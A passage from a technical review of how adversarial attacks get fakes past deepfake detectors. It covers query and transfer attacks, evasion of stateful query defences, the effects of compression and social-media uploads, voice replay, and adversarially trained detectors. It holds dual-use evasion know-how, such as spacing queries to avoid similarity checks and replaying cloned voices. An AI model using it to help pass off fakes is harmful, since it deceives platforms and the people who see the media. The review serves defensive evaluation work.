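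The resemblance between the detectors probably matters more. Serrano and colleagues trained all five of their detectors on the same videos with the same general procedure. Most pairs in the study by Mamede and colleagues differ in network, pretraining or training fakes, and often in all three. But even when both detectors had learned from the same fakes, the averaging attack's mean success rate was only 21% to 37%, so part of the gap remains unexplained. The two teams also used different attacks and chose their detectors' thresholds differently. Testing both attacks on the same detectors would show how much this matters.

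The RAID figures can't be converted into the share of fakes that evade detection, because the attack altered real photographs too. It also had twice the budget that Mamede and colleagues used.

A low attack success rate with one substitute is weak evidence that a detector is safe, since the substitute may have been a poor match. The oracle figure overstates the risk unless attackers can try dozens of versions.

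### Evidence from image fingerprints

Knowledge also helps attackers in the related task of hiding which generator made an image. Image generators leave faint identifying traces called fingerprints. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao (2025) and Marc Juarez tested how easily attackers could remove or forge them. The test covered 14 fingerprinting methods and 12 generators, according to the trade publication TV Technology. When attackers had full knowledge of the generator, their success rates for removing fingerprints were often above 80%. Simple attacks without any knowledge of its workings succeeded just over 50% of the time.

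Forging a fingerprint to make an image seem to come from another company's model worked less often, but half of the generators were vulnerable to it. No method was both highly accurate and resistant to attack in every scenario.

This study is only loosely comparable to attacks on deepfake detectors. It varied what attackers knew about the generator, whereas a substitute stands in for the detector, and an image without a fingerprint doesn't necessarily pass as a photograph. But here too, withholding information reduced the attackers' success without preventing it.

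### Using the detector's answers

An attacker doesn't need a substitute detector if the real one returns a score. The attacker alters the image slightly, submits it and keeps the alteration if the fake score falls. Testing the 150,528 colour values one at a time would take that many queries for a single step, so practical attacks alter many values at random in each query.

If the detector answers only "real" or "fake", most small changes to an image leave the answer the same. The attacker therefore starts from an image that the detector already accepts, such as a genuine photograph, and searches the blends between it and the fake for the point where the verdict changes. Ten queries, each halving the interval, locate that point to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The attacker then tests nearby images, looking for accepted ones that are closer to the fake.

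Both methods take many queries. Korgialas and colleagues say query attacks need hundreds to thousands of queries to the target. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports 10,000 to 50,000 for attacks on ordinary image classifiers that return only a label, when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. Detectors should be easier to attack because they have only two classes, so any wrong answer on a fake is the one the attacker wants.

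A good starting point lowers the cost sharply. In one experiment in the same paper, a yes/no attack on a classifier of everyday photographs needed 10,522 queries on average at a budget of 16/255. When the researchers started it from a change prepared on a substitute, it needed 2,350, and half of the images succeeded within 12 queries. *TIGA* (2026) applies the same combination to detectors of AI-generated images. It uses substitutes to find a promising direction, and then corrects that direction with the target's scores while the image is still being generated. A test that tries transfer and queries only separately can therefore overstate a detector's robustness. (Two query tests on deepfake detectors, by Hussain and others and by Mavali and colleagues, also involve compression, so the next section covers them.)

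The number of queries isn't the only cost. A flagged upload may lead to a ban, while an accepted one attracts no attention. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) therefore counts

cost = c · (flagged queries) + (accepted queries)

where c is the cost of a flagged query relative to an accepted one. In existing yes/no attacks, about half of the queries are flagged ones. If c = 10, an attack with 1,000 queries, half of them flagged, costs 5,500. An attack that needs 2,000 queries but has only 100 flagged costs 2,900, although it takes twice as many queries.

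### Uploading until something passes

The previous section described an attacker who uploads different generated faces until one passes. If a detector catches a share d of fakes, this takes 1/(1 − d) attempts on average:

| Detection rate | Average number of uploads | Uploads for a 95% chance that one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 29 |
| 95% | 20 | 59 |
| 99% | 100 | 299 |

These numbers assume that every upload has the same chance of passing, independent of the others. If the detector recognises almost everything from one generator, more faces from that generator won't help, and the attacker has to switch to another.

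The table also shows how much an upload limit helps. If a platform blocks an account after five uploads, an attacker has a 41% chance of getting at least one face past the 90% detector. With three accounts the chance is 79%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open another account.

### Limits and checks on suspicious queries

Neekhara and colleagues argued that services could easily stop query attacks by restricting queries and withholding scores. Withholding scores makes attacks take more queries, but attacks that use only the detector's yes/no answers still work. A query limit stops attacks that need thousands of queries, but half of the attacks that started from a good substitute needed at most 12, and it would not have stopped those.

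Services can also detect query attacks by looking for a long series of nearly identical files. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed an early defence of this kind, which stores each account's past queries and bans the account if a new query is too similar to them. An attacker can defeat it by spreading the queries over several accounts.

A later defence, Blacklight, compares each query with earlier queries from all users and rejects near-copies, so extra accounts don't help. It stores short codes calculated from the pixels instead of whole images, and clears the store about once a day. Its designers reported that none of the attacks they tried succeeded. They estimated that the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for the store to clear each time.

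Chen and colleagues had also devised query blinding, an attack on their own type of defence. It rotates, shifts or otherwise transforms each query so that it looks less like the others. Blacklight withstood this attack too. Transformations strong enough to hide the similarity also make the answers less useful to the attacker.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then tested Blacklight and three similar defences with an adaptive attack. The attacker uses early rejections to estimate how different two queries must be to avoid a match, then spaces later queries accordingly. When the researchers added this step to six existing attacks, the success rate of the best attacks rose from close to 0% to almost 100% against each of the four defences. The attacks still succeeded at a high rate after the researchers modified the defences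 in several ways. These tests used ordinary classifiers, but the defences examine only the queries, so a deepfake detector behind the same kind of check would probably have the same weakness.

The newest of these proposals, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), caught attacks after an average of 20 queries on small images and 45 on larger ones. The researchers ran five published attacks at the settings suggested for each, so the figures don't measure how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts, as in the test by Feng and colleagues. An attack that starts from a good substitute might also finish before the 45th query.

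They also report that Blacklight couldn't tell an attacker's similar queries from harmless ones. This is a serious problem for a public deepfake checker, because when a suspicious picture spreads online, many honest users will submit nearly identical copies of it, often with different compression. A strict similarity threshold would reject these copies, while a lenient one would let more attack queries through. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this kind of trade-off.

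Checks of this kind might detect an attacker who tries 60 versions of one fake, as the restricted oracle of Mamede and colleagues would require. They don't protect against someone who uploads 60 different faces, because those queries aren't similar.

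## Experiments with compression, resizing and other post-processing

In most of the attacks described so far, the altered file went straight to the detector. A picture posted online usually passes through a platform first, which shrinks it and compresses it again. This can erase both the traces a detector needs and the change an attacker made.

JPEG compression can erase both a generator's traces and an attacker's changes. It cuts an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mix of 64 patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Lower quality settings use larger steps. If the step is 20, a generator's trace with a strength of 6 and an attacker's change with a strength of 8 both become 0. Rounding can also magnify a change, as in the example from the section on adaptive tests.

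Post-processing also leaves traces of its own, such as abnormal compression patterns, as Gazis and colleagues point out.

### Four conditions instead of two

To separate these effects, a tester needs the same images in four conditions. This table gives the mean AUC of four detectors from a study by Mavali and colleagues, described in full below:

| | Not processed | Heavily processed |
|---|---|---|
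| Not attacked | 0.875 | 0.666 |
| Attacked | 0.000 | 0.282 |

Processing alone lowered the AUC by 0.209. The attack lowered it by 0.875 on unprocessed images and by 0.384 on processed ones. A tester who compared only unattacked, unprocessed images with attacked, processed ones would find a loss of 0.593 and might blame all of it on the attacker. Processing raised the AUC on attacked images, so a tester who measured only those might conclude that compression helps detectors.

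In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) altered only a strip covering 22% of each fake's height, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They calculated the perturbation through simulated resizing, compression and screenshot distortion. The AUC of their CLIP-based detector fell from 0.996 on clean images to 0.705 under this attack. They report no results for the processing alone or the attack alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop.

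The paper's figures also conflict. It reports 88.5% accuracy for the attack that got 78% of the fakes accepted as real, but on its balanced test set the accuracy could be at most 61%. Another table lists an AUC of 0.938 for an attack with the same description.

### Early tests on compressed video

In *Adversarial Deepfakes*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) tested whether attacks on video detectors survive compression. They altered 280 fake videos from FaceForensics++, 70 from each of four manipulation tools, with a budget of 16/255. The target detectors were MesoNet and XceptionNet, the network that Rössler and colleagues had used. The success rate was the share of all attacked frames that the detector classified as real.

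The plain attack ignored compression. The averaged attack used expectation over transformation, the averaging method from the section on adaptive tests, with random blur, noise, shifts and resizing. In the query attacks, the attacker knew how the system found and cropped faces but otherwise saw only the detector's scores. For the compressed condition, the researchers saved every frame as a JPEG.

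| Attack | Detector | Mean size of change (of 255) | Success, uncompressed | Success, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, plain | XceptionNet | 1.0 | 99.85% | 58.46% |
| Full access, plain | MesoNet | 1.8 | 98.15% | 92.72% |
| Full access, averaged | XceptionNet | 3.3 | 99.91% | 98.23% |
| Full access, averaged | MesoNet | 6.4 | 99.67% | 99.50% |
| Queries, plain | XceptionNet | 11.5 | 94.73% | 63.69% |
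| Queries, plain | MesoNet | 16.1 | 85.92% | 78.18% |
| Queries, averaged | XceptionNet | 12.0 | 96.19% | 83.94% |
| Queries, averaged | MesoNet | 13.5 | 86.43% | 78.33% |

The averaged attack fooled XceptionNet on 98.23% of the compressed frames and the plain attack on 58.46%, but the averaged attack also made larger changes to the frames. When both attacks made changes of about 2/255, the rates were 84.96% and 74.69%. Averaging therefore explains about 10 of the roughly 40 points between the two attacks, and larger changes explain the rest.

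The best-known figures from this work come from a UC San Diego article, *Deepfake Detectors can be Defeated, Computer Scientists Show for the First Time*. It gives attack success rates above 99% for uncompressed video and 84.96% for compressed video when attackers have full access to the detector, and 86.43% and 78.33% when they can only query it. These figures mix results from the two detectors. The 84.96% is XceptionNet's result from the equal-size comparison, while both query-only figures are for MesoNet, which was harder to fool than XceptionNet in that setting.

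The averaged attack also needed more queries, averaging 2,153 per frame compared with 985 for the plain one. At that rate, a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second would take about 646,000 queries.

The researchers also saved the full-access averaged videos in H.264, a common format for online video. At the setting Rössler and colleagues used for heavy compression, the attack still succeeded on 80.39% of frames against XceptionNet and 90.50% against MesoNet. The paper doesn't give the share of unattacked fakes that pass as real after the same compression. Some probably do, since this compression alone lowered XceptionNet's accuracy in the earlier study.

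A third detector judged seven frames at a time. Compression reduced the query attack's success rate against it from 87.99% to 24.43%. With averaging, the attack still succeeded on 51.02% of the compressed sequences, and with full access it succeeded on all of them.

### Simulated social media uploads

The study by Mavali and colleagues, first released in 2024 and revised in 2026, covers all four conditions for images. They tested two detectors built on CLIP (UnivFD and DRCT-CLIP) and two convolutional networks (DRCT-ConvB and Corvi), all trained on fakes made by Stable Diffusion 1.4.

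The 1,500 test images came in equal parts from three collections, each half real and half fake. Synthbuster supplied uncompressed photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. Chameleon contains fakes that people had failed to tell from photographs. The third set combined images from OpenAI's GPT-4o with photographs from the same source as Synthbuster's.

The researchers altered real and fake images with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and then processed them. Moderate processing shrank each image to 75% of its size and applied JPEG compression at quality 50 out of 100. Heavy processing blurred the image, halved its size, compressed it at quality 20 and added noise with a standard deviation of about 25/255.

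Except in the query attack, the attacker had no access to the target and used the other detectors as substitutes. The table gives the mean AUC over the four targets and three image sets:

| Attack | No processing | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| One substitute | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| Three substitutes | 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.500 |
| Three substitutes, random resizing | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.282 |
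| Same change for every image | 0.076 | 0.410 | 0.528 |
| Up to 500 queries per image | 0.738 | 0.657 | 0.571 |

Moderate processing hardly helped against the attack with random resizing. Even after heavy processing, which badly damages an image, the detectors tended to rank real images as more likely to be fake than the fakes.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, when the images were not attacked, the detectors caught 59.7% of fakes without processing, 48.5% after moderate processing and 34.8% after heavy processing. Under the resizing attack, they caught 0%, 0% and 2.1%, respectively.

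Detectors differed widely, which the averages don't show. UnivFD's AUC on unattacked images was 0.914 without processing and 0.897 after heavy processing, so a tester who tested only compression would have called it robust. But under the resizing attack, its AUC after the same processing was 0.479.

Mavali and colleagues suggest that CLIP-based detectors tolerate processing better because they rely more on what a picture depicts than on fine pixel patterns. The results under heavy processing support this, since the AUC of the two convolutional detectors fell to 0.468 and 0.559 while both CLIP-based detectors stayed above 0.73. But under moderate processing, DRCT-CLIP's AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.732, the largest drop of any detector.

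The numbers above come from the paper's main results table. The paper's running text and breakdown by image set show weaker attacks in several cases. For example, they give a mean AUC of 0.368 instead of 0.076 for the change shared by all images. The five attacks rank in the same order of strength on unprocessed images in both sets of figures.

### Why some changes survive

Averaging an attack over random transformations favours changes that still work after the file is altered. Suppose change A lowers the detector's score for a fake by 4 in the original file but has no effect after resizing, because it depends on exact differences between neighbouring pixels. Change B lowers the score by 2.5 in the original and by 2 after resizing. An attack calculated only on the original file will select A, while one that averages over both versions will select B, because B's average effect is 2.25 and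 A's is 2. If the score must fall by more than 1.8 for the fake to get past the detector, B works on both versions but A works only on the original.

The attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the platform will do. Hussain and colleagues prepared their changes using blur, noise, shifts and resizing, and the changes survived JPEG and H.264 compression. The strongest attack in the later image study used random transformations such as resizing, and it also survived JPEG compression. This is probably because all these operations weaken fine detail, so a change that survives one is likely to survive the others. Preparing changes this way also makes them more likely to fool other detectors, as in the tests by Neekhara and colleagues.

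The attack that applies the same change to every image is the most fragile under post-processing. Compared with unattacked images given the same processing, it reduced detector performance by 0.799 without processing, 0.391 after moderate processing and 0.138 after heavy processing. The resizing attack reduced it by 0.875, 0.786 and 0.384. Mavali and colleagues explain that a shared change is generic, so even small alterations can make it ineffective. It can't exploit the details of a particular picture, and it probably gets many fakes past the detector by a narrow margin that processing then removes.

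Budhkar and colleagues calculated a single change to use on every image, simulating platform processing so that the change would survive it. It still got 34.5% of fakes accepted as real, compared with 78% for changes made separately for each image.

Post-processing can also defeat attempts to recognise attacked files. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a method based on the idea that small edits to an attacked image, such as cropping the face, change several detectors' scores in a characteristic pattern. The method failed in realistic conditions because ordinary JPEG re-encoding produced the same pattern. A platform that used it would risk flagging harmless pictures that someone had only saved again.

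### Larger changes or better methods

An attacker could try to survive processing by making larger changes to the image. Mavali and colleagues compared budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 and found that larger budgets markedly reduced image quality but helped most attacks only a little. They conclude that the attack method matters more than the budget.

The conclusion is fair for unprocessed images, where the two best attacks had already reduced the AUC to almost zero at 8/255, leaving almost no room for a further drop. It may not hold after heavy processing, where the strongest attack left an AUC of 0.282 and a larger perturbation could still have lowered it.

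The study also measured visible damage at 8/255, using SSIM and LPIPS, the two similarity measures from the section on full access:

| Attack | SSIM (1 = identical) | LPIPS (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| One substitute | 0.917 | 0.093 |
| Three substitutes | 0.921 | 0.092 |
| Three substitutes, random resizing | 0.871 | 0.161 |
| Same change for every image | 0.875 | 0.156 |
| Up to 500 queries per image | 0.943 | 0.053 |

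Random resizing made the attack on three substitutes more durable but also more visible with the same budget. The query attack damaged the images least but was the weakest, which the researchers attributed partly to its limit of 500 queries. The averaged query attack on video used more than four times as many per frame.

### Simulation and real uploads

The simulated-upload study altered real images as well as fakes, so its AUC values, like those from RAID, don't show how many fakes would go undetected. Heavy processing is also visible, and a viewer may distrust a blurred, noisy picture even if a detector classifies it as real. The heavy-processing condition therefore applies mainly to files that people have shared many times.

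Mavali and colleagues also simulated the processing, because platforms restrict automated uploads and can change their processing at any time, which makes a test hard to repeat. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study of how to identify an image's generator, instead sent images through Facebook, Telegram and WeChat at the default settings and downloaded the results.

Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) ran the largest of these tests in *TrueFake*, sending 60,000 images, a third of them real, through each of Facebook, X and Telegram. They estimated JPEG quality settings of 61 to 92 on Facebook, 87 on X and 85 on Telegram, all of which compress images less than the setting of 50 in the moderate simulation. The simulated resizing was more realistic. Facebook shrinks wider images to a width of 720 pixels, and Telegram shrinks taller ones to a height of 800 pixels, so a 1,024 ×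 1,024 image is reduced to 70% of its original width and height on Facebook and 78% on Telegram. X left images of up to 768 × 768 pixels unchanged.

Dell'Anna and colleagues trained six detectors on images that had not passed through any platform. The table shows results for four of them on StyleGAN2 fakes and on photographs of faces. The detectors had trained on both kinds of image, so an unfamiliar generator can't explain the losses.

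| Detector | Images | Not shared | Facebook | Telegram | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR (compares neighbouring pixels) | fakes caught | 100% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| | photographs accepted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P2G (CLIP-based, no JPEG in training) | fakes caught | 93% | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| | photographs accepted | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MISLNet (learned pixel filters) | fakes caught | 100% | 72% | 69% | 98% |
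| | photographs accepted | 99% | 41% | 79% | 70% |
| CLIP-D (CLIP-based, JPEG in training) | fakes caught | 94% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| | photographs accepted | 95% | 79% | 93% | 93% |

NPR and P2G classified almost every image as real after it was uploaded, so anyone could have got these fakes past them just by posting them. MISLNet made the opposite error on Facebook, where it flagged 59% of the genuine photographs as fake. Comparing P2G with CLIP-D suggests that training on compressed images helps, although the two detectors also differ in other ways.

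In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) used FaceForensics++ videos shared on Facebook and YouTube in 2021, and in 2025 they shared videos on both platforms and on BlueSky. Four networks trained on unshared videos still recognised real videos after sharing, but missed many more fakes. Further training on shared videos recovered much of the loss.

They also built an emulator, which needs fewer than 50 uploaded videos per resolution. It re-encodes each original at different compression levels until the file is no larger than the platform's version, then applies the estimated settings to other videos. Further training on emulated videos worked about as well as training on shared ones, except for fakes made with the tool NeuralTextures, which were detected better after training on real uploads. Emulated videos also matched shared ones less consistently on YouTube and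 Facebook in 2025, because upload limits left the researchers with fewer examples for estimating the settings.

Neither upload study included an attacker, so both cover only the clean and processed conditions. An emulator fitted to real uploads would let a tester add the two attacked conditions without posting thousands of attacked files.

### Phone lines and replayed voices

A phone call removes more from a voice recording than an upload removes from an image, because it compresses speech heavily and can lose parts of it on the way. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, tested three detectors on several call formats combined with different rates of data loss, and the performance of all three declined significantly.

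Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested the detection of fake speech under seven phone and compression conditions. A simple classifier using 36 measurements of each recording had an equal error rate (where missed fakes and false alarms are equally common) of 9.5% before the change of channel and 23.5% after. A version using only four measurements, all of the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract, went from 17.0% to 22.9%. Its error rose much less, but only because it started out higher. The two were almost equal on compressed speech, so a test should report the error after processing as well as the size of the increase.

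As with images, compression can make detectors worse at recognising either genuine or fake audio. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested codecs that use neural networks to compress speech. At low data rates, two of them (DAC and EnCodec) mainly made detectors worse at recognising genuine speech, while a third, X-Codec, caused more errors on fake speech.

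Playing a recording through a loudspeaker and re-recording it changes it even more. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) did this with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, using genuine and synthetic speech in six languages. The equal error rate of their best detector rose from 4.7% to 18.2%.

They then retrained it on speech to which they had added the echo and colouring of the recording set-ups, and the rate after replay fell to about 11%. The table shows the share of recordings that the detector classified correctly before and after this retraining:

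| Speech | Original | Replayed | Original, retrained detector | Replayed, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, Bark | 82.6% | 40.7% | 83.0% | 56.9% |
| Fake, VITS | 82.2% | 53.4% | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Fake, XTTS v1.1 | 100.0% | 66.3% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| Fake, XTTS v2 | 100.0% | 59.4% | 99.8% | 73.6% |
| Genuine | 98.3% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 98.6% |

Replayed fakes escaped detection, but replaying genuine speech barely changed the verdicts. The retrained detector might do worse when deployed in unfamiliar rooms, because the echo in its training data came from the same set-ups as the test recordings.

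Noise doesn't explain the loss, because when Müller and colleagues added noise to the original recordings instead of replaying them, accuracy on the fakes changed by between −2.3 and +3.1 percentage points. They suspect that replaying removes the subtle traces of synthesis. The effect also varies with the equipment. *ReplayFactor* (2026) reports that two loudspeakers playing the same sentence weakened frequencies above 4 kHz differently, and that recordings made with smart glasses tended to be more distorted than those made with phones.

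Müller and colleagues note that changes calculated to fool a detector rarely survive being played aloud and re-recorded unless the attacker uses special techniques. But someone replaying a cloned voice may not need such changes. Replaying requires only a loudspeaker and a microphone, and before retraining, the best detector missed between 34% and 59% of the replayed fakes, depending on the speech generator.

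## Experiments on detectors hardened against attack

Most of the detectors described so far were trained only on unattacked files. Several teams have since tried to harden detectors by changing how they are trained, how they are designed or how they classify files. Unlike randomized smoothing, these defences offer no mathematical guarantee, and their test results depend heavily on whether anyone redesigned the attack after the defence was finalized.

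### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked files, with their correct labels, to a detector's training examples. The standard form looks for the network weights θ that minimize

(1/n) · Σ max loss(f_θ(x′), yᵢ), where the maximum runs over every x′ with d(xᵢ, x′) ≤ ε

The loss measures how wrong the detector's verdict is. The training program attacks the current network, adjusts the weights to correct the resulting errors, and then attacks the updated network. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested defences in 2018, a defence of this kind was the stronger of the two that survived.

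Serrano and colleagues used a simpler version. They prepared attacked copies of FaceForensics++ images and trained their five detectors from scratch on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% attacked images. Some mixtures used one attack (PGD, its one-step version FGSM, or the frequency-based FPBA), and others combined all three. In some cases they also generated the attacked images using several detectors instead of only the one they were training.

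Adversarial training barely reduced accuracy on clean images. On FaceForensics++, the mean AUC was 0.954 with ordinary training and between 0.943 and 0.955 with adversarial training. On clean Celeb-DF images, it rose from 0.798 to between 0.817 and 0.829.

The gain depended on where the attacked images came from. The table shows the share of attacked files that the detectors misjudged, averaged over the three attacks:

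| Attacked images in training | FaceForensics++, attack prepared on same detector | FaceForensics++, different detector | Celeb-DF, same detector | Celeb-DF, different detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, from several detectors | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
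| All three, from several detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Adversarial training removed most of the damage from attacks on familiar footage but almost none on Celeb-DF. When the attack came from the same detector, seven of the nine training mixtures tested made the Celeb-DF results worse. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had adapted too closely to the attacked images they trained on. The paper's "mitigation rate" sometimes contradicts these figures. For training with PGD images, it shows a 10.3% improvement on Celeb-DF even though the share of misjudged files rose from 53.0% to 58.4%, probably because the researchers calculated the rate for each detector before averaging.

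The overall averages hide how narrow the protection was. Averaging the paper's results for the five detectors separately for each attack gives the following shares of misjudged FaceForensics++ files:

| Attacked images in training | PGD test | FGSM test | FPBA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |
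| All three | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Each detector was nearly perfect against the attack it had trained on and much weaker against the others. Detectors trained on any two of the attacks still misjudged 30% to 36% of files under the third. FGSM fooled the PGD-trained detectors on 31% of files, even though it had the same budget of 9/255 and is normally the weaker attack. Their robust accuracy at that budget is therefore at most about 69%.

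The 0.1% in the PGD column is also too low to be a measure of robustness. A fake can score below a real file only if the detector misjudges at least one of them, so an AUC of 0.955 implies an error rate of at least 2% on unaltered files at any threshold, when real and fake files are equally common. The worst-case error can't be lower than that. The detectors probably learned to use the attack's noise as a clue. An attack pushes each file away from its true label, so the noise can reveal that label to a network that has seen enough of it.

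Such a clue disappears when the attacker changes the attack. But Serrano and colleagues attacked only the unhardened detectors, so their results show only that adversarial training stops reused attacks on familiar footage.

Fatima, Khan and Behzad (2025), in *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations*, came closer to the standard form of adversarial training. For each training image, they drew three edits from six families and trained on whichever edit produced the largest error in the current network. The families included recompression, slight warping, smoothing along seams, and replacing an image's noise with artificial grain. When judging a file, their detector also averages its output over three randomly shifted, brightened or recompressed copies.

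The detector reached an AUC of 1.00 on unaltered files and on all six types of edited files. But it had been trained on the same six types of edits, and nobody tested the finished detector against edits calculated to fool it. The test set had only 240 images, and even zero errors on that many images are compatible with a true error rate of about 1.2%. Because every score was perfect, the test also can't show whether the defence reduces accuracy.

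### Features that change little under attack

A CLIP-based detector classifies an image using only the numbers that CLIP produces for it, so an attack that can't change those numbers much can't change the result much. RobustCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images to keep its output close to the original output.

Mavali and colleagues put RobustCLIP into the detector UnivFD and retrained only the final linear layer on ordinary real and fake images. They tested two versions, with features hardened at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The table shows their results under the strongest attack from the previous section, which prepares changes on three substitutes with random resizing at a budget of 8/255:

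| Detector | AUC, unaltered | AUC, attacked | AUC, attacked and moderately processed | Fakes caught at 5% false alarms, unaltered | Fakes caught at 5% false alarms, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UnivFD | 0.914 | 0.001 | 0.060 | 65.9% | 0.0% |
| Hardened at 2/255 | 0.883 | 0.605 | 0.757 | 62.4% | 16.9% |
| Hardened at 4/255 | 0.844 | 0.722 | 0.772 | 54.4% | 29.7% |

(The paper's running text gives the attacked AUC of the two hardened versions as 0.689 and 0.757.)

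This is a large improvement for a small design change, but the more strongly hardened version's detection rate on ordinary fakes was 11.5 percentage points lower than the original detector's.

Mavali and colleagues state that the hardened versions faced the same attacks as the original detectors, and they don't describe recomputing the attacks. The strongest attack used three substitutes, all ordinary detectors without robust features. The plain PGD results also suggest that nobody attacked the hardened versions with full access. PGD lowered the original UnivFD's AUC to 0.001, as a full-access attack would, but it lowered the AUC of the version hardened at 2/255 only to 0.723. The attack through substitutes lowered it further, to 0.605. Full access should never make an attack weaker, so either the PGD images came from the original UnivFD or the PGD attack was weak.

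An attacker who knew about the defence could train a simple classifier on RobustCLIP, a published model, and use it as the substitute. In the transfer experiments by Mamede and colleagues, both types of attack worked better when the substitute shared the target's pretraining. Mavali and colleagues present the defence as a preliminary demonstration.

### Attacks that change the picture's content

All these defences target small changes to pixel values. In a 2024 paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Abdullah and colleagues attacked detectors by changing the image generator itself, without adding noise. According to Shahjahan and colleagues, the attacker starts with a generator, a text description such as "a smiling face", and a substitute detector built from a general-purpose image network. The attacker then adjusts the generator's weights until its pictures match the description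 and the substitute classifies them as real.

Abdullah and colleagues tested eight detectors published between 2018 and 2024, and all of them had a significant loss in recall, the share of fakes that a detector catches. In the worst case, the recall loss was 88.35% for a detector that uses frequency patterns and 70.85% for the ResNet-50 design from 2020.

They recommended adversarial training as an immediate remedy. But they also showed that an attacker can adversarially train the substitute too and use it to produce a new kind of fake that still significantly degrades the hardened detector's performance.

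Shahjahan and colleagues then ran seven newer detectors, with their published weights, on one of the image collections from that work. Six had accuracies between 48.7% and 66.0%, and the seventh, D³ (a separate project from the D³ dataset), reached 81.9%. The D³ detector passes an image and a copy with shuffled patches through CLIP and compares the two results.

D³ also had trouble with unattacked images. Its accuracy on pictures from generators that users had customised was between 68.6% and 89.3%. The lowest figure, for an add-on that only makes pictures sharper, was below D³'s accuracy on every set of attacked images. Unfamiliar generators may therefore explain much of the loss of accuracy that the paper attributes to attacks.

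To harden D³, Shahjahan and colleagues changed it in three ways. They rotated the shuffled patches as well, so that the detector would rely less on what the picture shows. They added a third branch that receives only the noise that a denoising network removes from the image. And they added statistics up to the fourth order, including kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

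kurtosis = average of ((v − μ)/σ)⁴

The kurtosis of a set of numbers v is the average of ((v − μ)/σ)⁴, where μ is their mean and σ is their standard deviation. If half of 100 frequency strengths are +1 and half are −1, their mean is 0, their variance is 1 and their kurtosis is 1. If 98 of them are 0 and the other two are about +7.07 and −7.07, the mean and variance are the same, but the kurtosis is 50. A generator that enlarges a small grid leaves spikes like these in the frequency spectrum, and an attack that only alters the content may not remove them.

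The new D³ reached 97.15% accuracy on the set where the original had reached 81.9%. This was its best result, and its accuracy on six other attacked sets ranged from 91.2% to 94.8%. The researchers also applied parts of the method to the five weakest detectors from the 2024 study. The frequency detector's recall loss under its most damaging attack fell from 88.35% to 9.8%, but a detector that judges small patches still had a recall loss of 58.6% under the same attack. For two of the five, the researchers couldn't reproduce the original results, which differed from theirs by up to 64 percentage points.

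It is hard to say which change improved D³. The training images included unattacked pictures from the same 2024 collection, so the new version was trained on related images that the published one was not. Versions that used statistics only up to the first, second or third order reached 79.0% to 85.3%, so the extra training images alone probably don't explain the gain.

The fourth-order statistic, kurtosis, is also a doubtful explanation for the jump from 79.6% to 97.15%. According to the paper, the hardened D³ computes its statistics across the three branches, so each calculation uses three numbers. Any three numbers that aren't all equal have a kurtosis of exactly 1.5. If the program follows this description, the kurtosis carries no information about the image, and something else produced the jump. The noise branch is one candidate, but the researchers didn't test its effect separately because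 training a full version takes more than two weeks. They also compared the two versions of D³ only on attacked images, so any loss of accuracy on clean images is unknown.

### The same detector under a direct attack

Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, also tested D³. Both teams cite Yang and colleagues' 2025 CVPR paper for the detector and used it as published. Hashmi's team collected 1,000 real images and 1,000 fakes from five generators, none of which the detector had trained on, and attacked it directly with PGD at a budget of 8/255. The attack reduced the number of fakes D³ classified correctly from 736 to 24, and the number of real images from 942 to 11.

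| Version of D³ | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2,000 unaltered images | 83.9% |
| As published | the same images after a direct attack | 1.75% |
| As published | existing set of content-altering attacks | 81.9% |
| Hardened | the same existing set | 97.15% |
| Hardened | direct attack | not tested |

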